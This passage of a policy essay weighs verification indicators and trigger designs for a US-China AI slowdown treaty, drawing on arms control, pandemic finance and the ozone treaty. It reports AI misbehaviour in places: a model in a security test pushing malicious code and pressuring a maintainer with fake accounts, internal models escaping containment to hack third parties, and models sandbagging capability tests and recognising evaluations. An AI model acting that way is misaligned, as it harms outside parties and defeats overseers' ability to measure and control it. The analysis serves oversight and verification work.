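MIRI and the others disagree partly about when a slowdown would be most useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones go wrong. The AI Futures Project likewise wants most of the extra time late in the process, when the risk of moving too fast is greatest and capable AI can help with safety work. On this view, an early limit uses up political goodwill to gain months that aren't very useful, and a trigger is the natural way to save the slowdown for later. But the late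 period may last only a few months, and the institutions that measure whether the trigger has been met have to be working by then. MIRI would set them up at the beginning, with American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres. Supporters of a trigger could adopt that part of MIRI's draft and delay the limits until a threshold is crossed, but both countries would then have to accept inspections well before they accepted any restraint.

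## Which warning signs could rival states both verify?

How much inspection Washington and Beijing would have to accept depends on what they choose to watch. Satellites can photograph a new data centre, but they can't show how much of a company's research its AI does. Rivals also have to be pickier about signposts than flood planners. Each will suspect the other's figures, and neither will want to hand over its technology to prove that a number is right. A shared indicator should therefore pass five tests:

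- It tracks the danger, rising when the danger rises and not otherwise.
- It moves early enough to leave time for the agreed action.
- Both sides can measure it, or can check the other's measurement.
- Measuring it reveals few military or commercial secrets.
- It is hard to dispute, even for a government that would prefer a different answer.

These tests conflict because outsiders can most easily count the inputs to AI, such as chips and electricity, but the danger depends on what the resulting systems can do. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear weapons and settled for counting what they could see.

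### Silos instead of warheads

In May 1972, in the SALT I talks, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines. Both governments cared more about warheads, but a warhead sits inside a missile, and neither would let the other's inspectors look. Silos are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build, so each side could count the other's by satellite. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

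The launcher count was hard to dispute, but it soon stopped reflecting the danger. Between 1970 and 1975, the United States put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650 without changing the number of launchers. Negotiators responded in the SALT II treaty of 1979 by agreeing that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. SALT II never entered into force, but the START I treaty of 1991 assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, which inspectors could check.

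Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a missile silo, and measuring compute, like counting silos, can miss gains in capability. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, much as the Minuteman III fitted more warheads into the same silo.

### Training compute and chip stocks

Compute appeals to regulators because it depends on physical chips that only a few companies can make. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

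The best-known threshold in law is in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use them. It can change the figure through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers granted by the legislature. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. This is quicker than passing the Act was, but the United States and China have no common executive that could update a shared threshold this way.

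President Biden's 2023 order set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Among the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a 10,000-fold spread. All sides can calculate compute, so the spread reflects disagreement about how much is dangerous.

Any compute threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If they become three times more efficient each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations when the EU adopted its Act in mid-2024 takes about 6 × 10²³ by the end of 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full version of MIRI's draft treaty, gives two examples of near-frontier models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, with about 5 × 10²⁴. Both were below the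 EU's threshold. Under one proposal, the parties would review the threshold each year, but it could be out by a factor of three between reviews. A review every two months, close to what some compute specialists recommend, would keep the error to about 20%.

Compute used after the main training run weakens the measure further. The EU's total is meant to include fine-tuning and other work that improves a model before release. It doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions, although many models do better when they can reason for longer. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can also gain abilities from it, but the compute used to develop those abilities is counted only in the larger model's total.

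A country's stock of chips is a cruder measure than the compute used in a particular training run, but it is easier to check. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites). The United States and its allies control much of the supply chain, so Washington can estimate how many foreign chips China has bought, though smuggled and Chinese-made chips are harder to count. Beijing can learn a good deal about American stocks from companies' accounts and building plans.

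Inspectors first need to know whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which a chip count can't show. Scher and colleagues expect robust checks to require ongoing physical access initially. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits, but they still need to be developed. Until then, it might help to adopt a counting rule like SALT II's, under which the parties would treat any large unmonitored cluster as if it were training a frontier model. The rule would penalise some harmless data centres, but their owners could avoid the penalty by letting inspectors in.

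An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, the 16 chips that MIRI would allow in an unmonitored cluster need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²². The limit on cluster size is therefore much better at stopping a secret frontier run than at stopping small experiments, which researchers can use to find better algorithms.

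### Energy use and construction

Either side can watch the other's power lines, cooling equipment and building work without permission. Epoch AI already estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images and public documents, and intelligence agencies presumably do better. A large site takes a year or more to build, so spotting construction also gives early warning.

Energy data are most useful for ruling out violations. An H100 draws around 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them and do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁷ operations, an observer who knew the site's power supply and chip type could be fairly sure that the site had not broken the limit in that time. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so the observer would have to update the estimate with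 each generation.

By the same arithmetic, a 90-day run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 3,200 H100s and 4.5 megawatts, which is unremarkable for an industrial site. Outside observers can spot a huge training centre, but they can't find every run that would matter under a low threshold. They also can't tell whether a company is building to serve more customers or to train a bigger model.

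### Testing what models can do

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger. For METR's time-horizon measure, models attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve that predicts a model's success rate from how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The experts are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

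METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original data showed it doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over a year, task length would grow about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate and about tenfold at the newer one.

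The error range is wide. In a March note on its method, METR (2026) said that the choice of tasks alone often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At the time, it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR has since added longer tasks, so the range may have changed, but a factor of two would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 20 and 80 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, two honest governments could disagree by about seven months on when the same trigger was crossed.

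A treaty could avoid part of this error by using ratios. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between two models stays the same. The parties could therefore name a reference model that both can run and set the trigger at, say, four times its horizon on the same tasks. However, equal ratios do not always represent equal advances. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty for AI. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty increases almost regularly with task length, so ratios should work better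 at today's horizons than they did a few years ago.

Longer horizons are also harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and was using estimates for the rest. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. This is a problem for a trigger, because a government needs an upper limit to show that its company's model is still below the threshold.

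High benchmark scores don't always carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a time horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real tasks inside OpenAI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September's best models, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that high scores didn't carry over when Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

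The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes another problem with composite indices. Nobody has a scale on which each point marks the same increase in capability, as each degree does for temperature. An index can still rank models, but a treaty that attached obligations to every five points would be using unequal steps. Negotiators would probably do better with a specific test for each danger, such as whether a model can break into a standard protected network without help. They would also have to standardize the instructions and tools that testers give the model, since changing either can change the score a lot.

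The United States and China don't have equal access to each other's models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can download and run them. Chinese testers mostly have to use American companies' online services, which the companies can block. Neither government can test an unreleased model without help. METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release, which it could do only because Anthropic gave it access.

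METR also depends on developers for evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This may be adequate for a voluntary evaluation by evaluators the company trusts, but the Chinese government wouldn't rely on an American company's questionnaire. An agreement would need testers from both countries to run the tests on the developer's premises, without taking the model weights away.

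The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese regulators already require companies to register and test models, and argues that both countries would gain from sharing advances in testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the risk that cooperation could spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information, and finds verification methods and shared protocols among the areas better suited to it. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be among the harder ones to share, because good questions can reveal which steps matter.

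### How much research AI does

If AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress could speed up faster than governments can respond. An indicator of this would closely track one of the main dangers. Negotiators would first have to decide whether it should measure AI's share of the work or its effect on the pace of research. These could differ widely, because a company's AI could write nearly all its code while research sped up only a little, if researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish.

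METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

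*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A compute trigger would therefore have missed it. That is a strong reason for an agreement to include even a poor measure of automated research.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. Anthropic would thus least want Beijing to have the evidence most likely to convince it. Redaction can also change a report's message. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of Anthropic's August report added that the acceleration might plausibly exceed a factor of two, which the public version did not say.

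Full access might not settle the disagreement either, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measured acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. In its own analysis of the wider industry, Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have worked hardest to improve. For now, automated research is better suited to confidential reporting within each country than to a trigger that rivals share.

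### Serious incidents

An incident is a persuasive warning sign because something has gone wrong, but it comes late, and a rival state may not hear about it. Two cases from 2026 show the difficulty.

In July, during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm and published its investigation in October. Because it ran the test, it was well placed to reconstruct what the model had done. Outsiders had much less evidence. Someone watching the project might have seen the code and the accounts, but a human hacker could easily have produced both.

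The other case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The Center for American Progress says that in recent incidents of this kind, internal models "escaped containment and hacked third parties". An attack on another company can leave traces with both the victim and the developer, so either may notice it first, and a developer that wanted to hide the attack might also need the victim's silence. A foreign government could detect the attack independently only by watching one of the networks, and would still have to work out that an AI was responsible. Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, so the Chinese government had its own reason to want to know about the attack.

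Domestic law already requires some reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, though that rule isn't specific to AI.

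These reports go to the developer's or operator's own regulators, and a rival government has no right to see them. The new US-China channel could carry them if the two governments agreed on a definition, a deadline, and whether near misses count. Under a definition that required injury or serious damage, neither government would have had to report the British test, even though it showed a model deceiving a real person. A broader definition would produce more reports, but it would make the country with the more honest companies look more dangerous.

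### What inspectors could do today

The two governments can already watch construction, estimate power use and chip stocks, and test each other's public models without cooperating. They need cooperation to learn what a cluster is computing, what an unreleased model can do, or how much research AI now does in place of people.

Researchers disagree about how soon rival states could cooperate in this way. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough. Inspectors would work alongside employees in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, making an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible at known sites, but inspectors would also have to find any others. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious. They expect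 that states will eventually be able to combine six largely independent methods, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers, but many of the devices don't yet exist or still need serious testing. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on people, and both governments would worry about spies among them.

The most practical arrangement is probably to use chips and power to decide which sites inspectors visit, training compute to decide which models they test, and test results to decide whether a limit applies. Incidents could trigger immediate notification and extra tests. Each indicator would then be used only for the decision it is good enough to support, and a low compute threshold would be easier to accept because crossing it would lead to a test rather than a ban.

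| Indicator | Tracks the danger | Moves early | Both sides can measure it | Reveals few secrets | Hard to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and chip stocks | Partly, and less each year | Yes | Chip stocks roughly; training runs only with inspectors | Mostly | Mostly |
| Capability evaluations | Well, for the skill tested | Partly, because models improve in jumps | Public models mostly; unreleased ones only with access | Partly | Partly |
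| AI's share of research | Very well | Yes | No, except from inside the company | No | No |
| Serious incidents | Well, but only after the fact | No | Only if the developer, victim or tester reports them | Partly | The event mostly; its cause less so |
| Energy use and construction | Weakly | Yes | Yes, for large sites | Yes | Size yes, purpose no |

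## How do triggers fail or get gamed?

Negotiators can pick good indicators and still write a trigger that fails. Some of the best evidence comes from public health, where governments and lenders tied money and legal powers to thresholds and then faced epidemics.

### Conditions that took too long to meet

Money to fight the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 arrived slowly, so in 2016 the World Bank launched a facility to pay for outbreak response in the world's poorest countries. Part of its insurance came from catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose some or all of their capital if a defined disaster happens. The riskier class paid 11.1 percentage points above Libor, then a standard benchmark rate, according to GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bonds’ failings don’t invalidate ILS yet*. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, quotes a brochure that promised payment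 "within days of an outbreak".

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a COVID-19 payout, all of which had to hold:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- The running total of cases had reached 250.
- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
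- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially, according to an outside firm, AIR Worldwide.

The World Bank counted from 31 December 2019, as Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* (2020) reports.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an emergency | 30 |
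| 24 March | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition | 91 |
| 16 April | AIR's report confirms this | 107 |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them | 274 |

AIR needed two weeks of data each time it measured growth, so more than two weeks passed before anyone confirmed that cases had met the last condition. The World Bank defends itself by noting that the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world total. The payout to those countries was also larger than the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But 0.62% implies that there were already about 750,000 cases worldwide by then, and the rules did not allow countries to spend the money on preparing for an outbreak.

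The bonds paid nothing for another epidemic, the Ebola outbreak that killed 2,169 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. GlobalCapital reported that this was because too few people had died in any second country. The same facility's more flexible cash fund paid $50 million towards that outbreak in 2019, so pairing a strict trigger with a looser one has had some success. However, a committee had to approve each cash payment, so the fund depended on judgement, which the bonds were meant to avoid. The World Bank didn't renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020, so nobody has found out whether a faster version would work.

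Investors want strict conditions because they lose money when a trigger fires. A government whose companies would have to slow down has the same incentive, so it will probably ask for waiting periods and extra confirmation. If the length of tasks that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it would slightly more than double in the 118 days between the start of the outbreak and the allocation of the money.

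### Alarms that officials can postpone

WHO's emergency declarations have no numerical threshold. The Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of experts and the affected country. This flexibility should have made declarations faster than the bonds' triggers, and they were in 2020 but not in 2014.

WHO publicly called the Ebola outbreak "unprecedented" in April 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until 8 August. Experienced staff and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had sent warnings from the field. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO had appointed, called the delay unjustifiable. A separate review reached a similar conclusion. Ashish Jha, one of the experts behind that review, said in Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015) that people at WHO knew by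 spring that the outbreak was getting out of control.

WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014 partly because the data were poor. National authorities initially denied some cases, and organisations used conflicting definitions. But the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel also found that WHO was reluctant to challenge governments and worried about the affected countries' trade. WHO had been criticised for declaring an emergency over H1N1 influenza in 2009, which made it more hesitant in 2014. An apparent false alarm can therefore contribute to a later miss, a risk negotiators should consider before setting a trigger very low.

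In January 2020, WHO's expert advisers disagreed over whether to declare COVID-19 an emergency. Several thought it was too early because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature" (WHO 2020). The Director-General declared one a week later, on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concludes that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the declaration was about eight days late.

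Most governments then delayed far longer than WHO had. On 30 January, there were 98 cases outside China, in 18 countries. Many governments took concerted action only in March, when WHO was already calling the outbreak a pandemic and 118,000 cases had been reported worldwide. The January declaration was the highest alert available under the health rules, which gave the word "pandemic" no legal meaning. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thinks that governments underestimated the threat and that waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. The rules also put more emphasis on what governments should not do, such as closing borders unnecessarily, than on what they should do. In adaptive planning terms, the declaration was hardly a trigger, because it did not automatically lead to strong action.

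Both the Ebola panel in 2015 and WHO's committee in 2020 recommended an intermediate level of alert, which officials could declare earlier and with less at stake. Governments still haven't tried this, and their 2024 amendments to the health rules added a higher level of alert instead. The later panel also wanted WHO to assume that any new respiratory disease spreads between people until evidence suggests otherwise. AI has at least one precedent for this kind of default. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that they were unnecessary.

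### When people aim at the number

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. French employment law provides a well-studied example. A company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a sharp drop in the number of companies between 49 and 50 employees. It estimated that the rules impose a cost on employers above the threshold equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

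In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found that 1,213 companies reported 49 employees in their tax filings in 2018, while only 537 reported 50. But when they counted the same companies' employees from social security records, which official bodies check, they found no marked bunching below 50.

Many companies had therefore probably reported the wrong number rather than stopped hiring. The tax authority neither checks the headcount nor uses it, and a third of filings leave it out. *Les entreprises sous-déclarent leur effectif à 49 salariés* (Institut des politiques publiques, 2022) points out that a wrong figure has very little consequence for a company. An employer who fears the obligations therefore has good reason to report 49. The threshold may still have some real effect. Mikayelyan and colleagues found slightly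 more companies with 30 to 50 employees than a theoretical distribution predicts, and those companies grew slightly more slowly.

An AI treaty would need to distinguish the same two responses. A developer might train a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold, which at least limits the size of the training run, or train the large model and underreport the compute used. The French records suggest that a second source of data, collected for another purpose and checked by someone else, is a good way to tell them apart. For AI, that could mean comparing reported compute with electricity use.

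France has also tried making the threshold less abrupt. Since 2020, many of the obligations have applied only after a company has stayed at or above the threshold for five consecutive years, and a full calendar year below it resets the count. In tax filings, there were 38% as many companies with 50 or 51 employees as with 48 or 49 in 2017, and 52% as many in 2022. However, the gap had started to narrow before the change, and the better records show no effect so far. The same rule would not work for frontier AI in any case, because five years is several generations of models, and a developer could reset the count by staying below the threshold for a calendar year.

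### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when somebody is testing them, and some have deliberately done badly. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score could prevent its release. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, concluded in February 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

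Deliberate underperformance on capability tests matters more for a treaty than for a company's internal policy. If a model hides an ability from its own developer, the developer and both governments may honestly report that the model is below the threshold. A government that suspects its rival of cheating would also find it hard to tell whether a low score came from a weak model, a model that deliberately failed, or a developer that had trained it to fail.

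OpenAI and Apollo tried to train models not to deceive. Deception in their tests became much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced deception, and they could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Evaluators have also tried making tests more realistic and examining models' internal workings, but neither method can yet guarantee that tests reveal everything a model can do.

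High scores on capability tests should count for more than low ones. A model can easily score below its ability, but it can't reliably complete difficult tasks it lacks the ability to do, unless it exploits a loophole or has memorized the answers. An agreement could let a high score trigger a limit by itself but require other evidence, such as training records that inspectors have examined, before a low score could lift one.

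### When honest reporting is penalised

In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of the safety reports it received from people who worked with aircraft. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Under a trigger based on reported incidents, Danish aviation would have appeared to become twice as safe.

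Prosecution can have a similar effect. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned a take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cites the case as an example of unwarranted prosecutions producing a "don't get caught" culture.

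Denmark changed its law in 2001, with unanimous support in parliament, to make reporting in civil aviation mandatory. Reports were confidential and did not lead to punishment for the people who made them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) recommended this combination as the best incentive to report. The aviation authority was still presenting the system to other countries in 2007, which suggests it was satisfied with the results.

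Countries face the same incentives. During the Ebola epidemic, more than 40 governments restricted travel or trade beyond what WHO had recommended. The restrictions hurt the countries that had reported cases and made it harder for medical staff and supplies to reach them. Médecins Sans Frontières, quoted in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, objected that such bans "frighten people out of declaring". The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested insurance to compensate countries for economic damage after they reported an outbreak. The pandemic bonds did not test this idea, because they paid for the medical response and not for lost trade.

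Confidentiality is harder to offer between rival countries than within one, since each government wants to know what happened in the other country. An agreement could still protect those who report near misses. If a company or government reported one promptly, the report could lead to a joint technical review without counting towards a limit. If inspectors found an unreported incident, it would count. The trigger would then be less informative, but the parties would be more likely to hear about problems.

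### Limits that go out of date

American controls on exports of AI chips to China lost much of their effect within a year. The October 2022 rules restricted chips based on their performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then legally designed chips for the Chinese market that stayed below the limits, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that these chips could be nearly as useful as the restricted ones for training AI models.

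In October 2023 BIS dropped data-exchange speed from the test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. It also required companies to notify the government before exporting certain chips just below the limit. The new rules covered many more products, including some powerful gaming chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, another compliant chip, and sold it in China until the US government required a licence in April 2025.

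The government had tried regular revision, a second measure and a reporting zone below the threshold, and Nvidia had still found a legal way to keep selling. The controls had some effect, because the chips Nvidia could sell were less capable in some respects than its best. But a single government had needed a year to correct its own rule, even though it didn't need anyone else's consent. A compute threshold in a treaty would face the same pressure from developers, and it would also become outdated as algorithms improved, even if nobody tried to avoid it.

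A reporting zone below the limit is still worth having. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations and required notification of runs of 10²⁵ or more, the parties would learn about most new ways of getting more from less compute before those gave them reason to change the limit. Reviews could then start from a record of what developers had trained.

### Do several signs work better than one?

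An obvious response to unreliable indicators is to use several. Suppose an agreement has three, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given review. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another.

If any one sign is enough to trigger a limit, the agreement misses a real danger only when all three signs miss it. The chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so detection is 99.2%. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If all three signs are required, detection is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and false alarms are 0.1³, or 0.1%. If at least two are required, detection is (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³, or 89.6%, and false alarms are (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

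Requiring two of the three signs looks like the best compromise, especially because most reviews will probably take place when there is no danger. If the danger is real in 5% of reviews, an alarm is correct only about 16% of the time under the any-one rule, compared with about 63% under the two-sign rule. Even so, with a 2.8% false-alarm rate, 20 quarterly reviews over five years would have a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

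The pandemic bonds paid out only if every condition was met. If six independent conditions were each 80% likely to be met in a real emergency, the chance of a payout would be only 26%. The actual conditions weren't independent, because most relied on the same national counts of cases and deaths. Low testing in a country could therefore leave several conditions unmet at once.

AI indicators could have shared errors too. A model might recognise and deliberately fail several tests, or a single faulty estimate of computing power might distort several readings. Suppose that a common cause makes all three indicators miss 10% of real dangers, and that a common cause sets off all three in 5% of harmless cases. Each indicator still has an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate overall, and any other errors are independent.

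| Signs required | Detection, independent | Detection, shared errors | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 89.9% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Any two | 89.6% | 86.9% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 63.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The chance of missing a real danger rises from 0.8% to 10.1% under the any-one rule, and the chance of a false alarm rises about fiftyfold under the all-three rule. If the indicators always made the same errors, each of the three rules would give 80% detection and 10% false alarms, and the second and third indicators would add no information.

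A party that controls two of the indicators can do more damage. If it hides both signs, neither the two-sign rule nor the all-three rule will ever fire, but the any-one rule still catches 80% of real dangers through the remaining indicator. If the party instead fakes both signs, perhaps to impose a limit on a rival that is ahead, it can trigger the two-sign rule at will, but the all-three rule holds false alarms to 10%. None of the three rules protects against both hiding and faking.

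Negotiators therefore need to consider who controls the indicators as well as how many there are. If no party controls more than one, a party that hides its indicator reduces detection under the two-sign rule to 64%, because both of the others must then be positive. That is a serious loss, but the agreement can still work. The agreement could also count a missing or obstructed reading as positive, so that a party could not avoid a limit by refusing access. The party would then have to falsify the reading, which is riskier when inspectors can compare it with other records.

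The number of signs required could also depend on the response. One sign might trigger an inspection within days, while a limit on training would require two. If errors are independent, 99.2% of real dangers would lead to at least an inspection, and the false alarms, at a rate of 27.1%, would mostly take up inspectors' time. The inspection would serve as the intermediate alert that health officials wanted and never got, provided that neither government could veto it.

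## Can a treaty tighten without fresh ratification?

Any number that negotiators write into an AI treaty will go out of date, and ordinary ratification is too slow to keep correcting it. Governments have dealt with this problem in treaties on the ozone layer and shipping. They ratify once, and later changes to certain parts of the treaty can bind them without another vote at home.

### How the ozone treaty adjusts its limits

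The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten those limits through a procedure called adjustment. The current rules, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, work like this:

1. Expert panels assess the science and the available technology, at least every four years.
2. A party uses those assessments to propose a new limit or date. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
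3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN notifies every party, and six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

A party can avoid an adjustment it dislikes only by leaving the Protocol, which takes a year's notice. However, governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows what a powerful country would do if the others outvoted it.

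The voting rule itself has changed. In the Ozone Secretariat's copy of the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the most weight to the rich countries that used most of the chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that governments replaced this with separate majorities of rich and poor countries, so that neither group could impose a limit on the other.

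### CFCs, from a half cut to a ban

In 1987 governments agreed that by 1998 they would halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties then adjusted the schedule twice in under three years. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the first adjustment, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A* gives the current limits.

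| Decision | In force | Limit on CFC consumption, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|---|
| Original Protocol, September 1987 | January 1989 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London adjustment, June 1990 | March 1991 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen adjustment, November 1992 | September 1993 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

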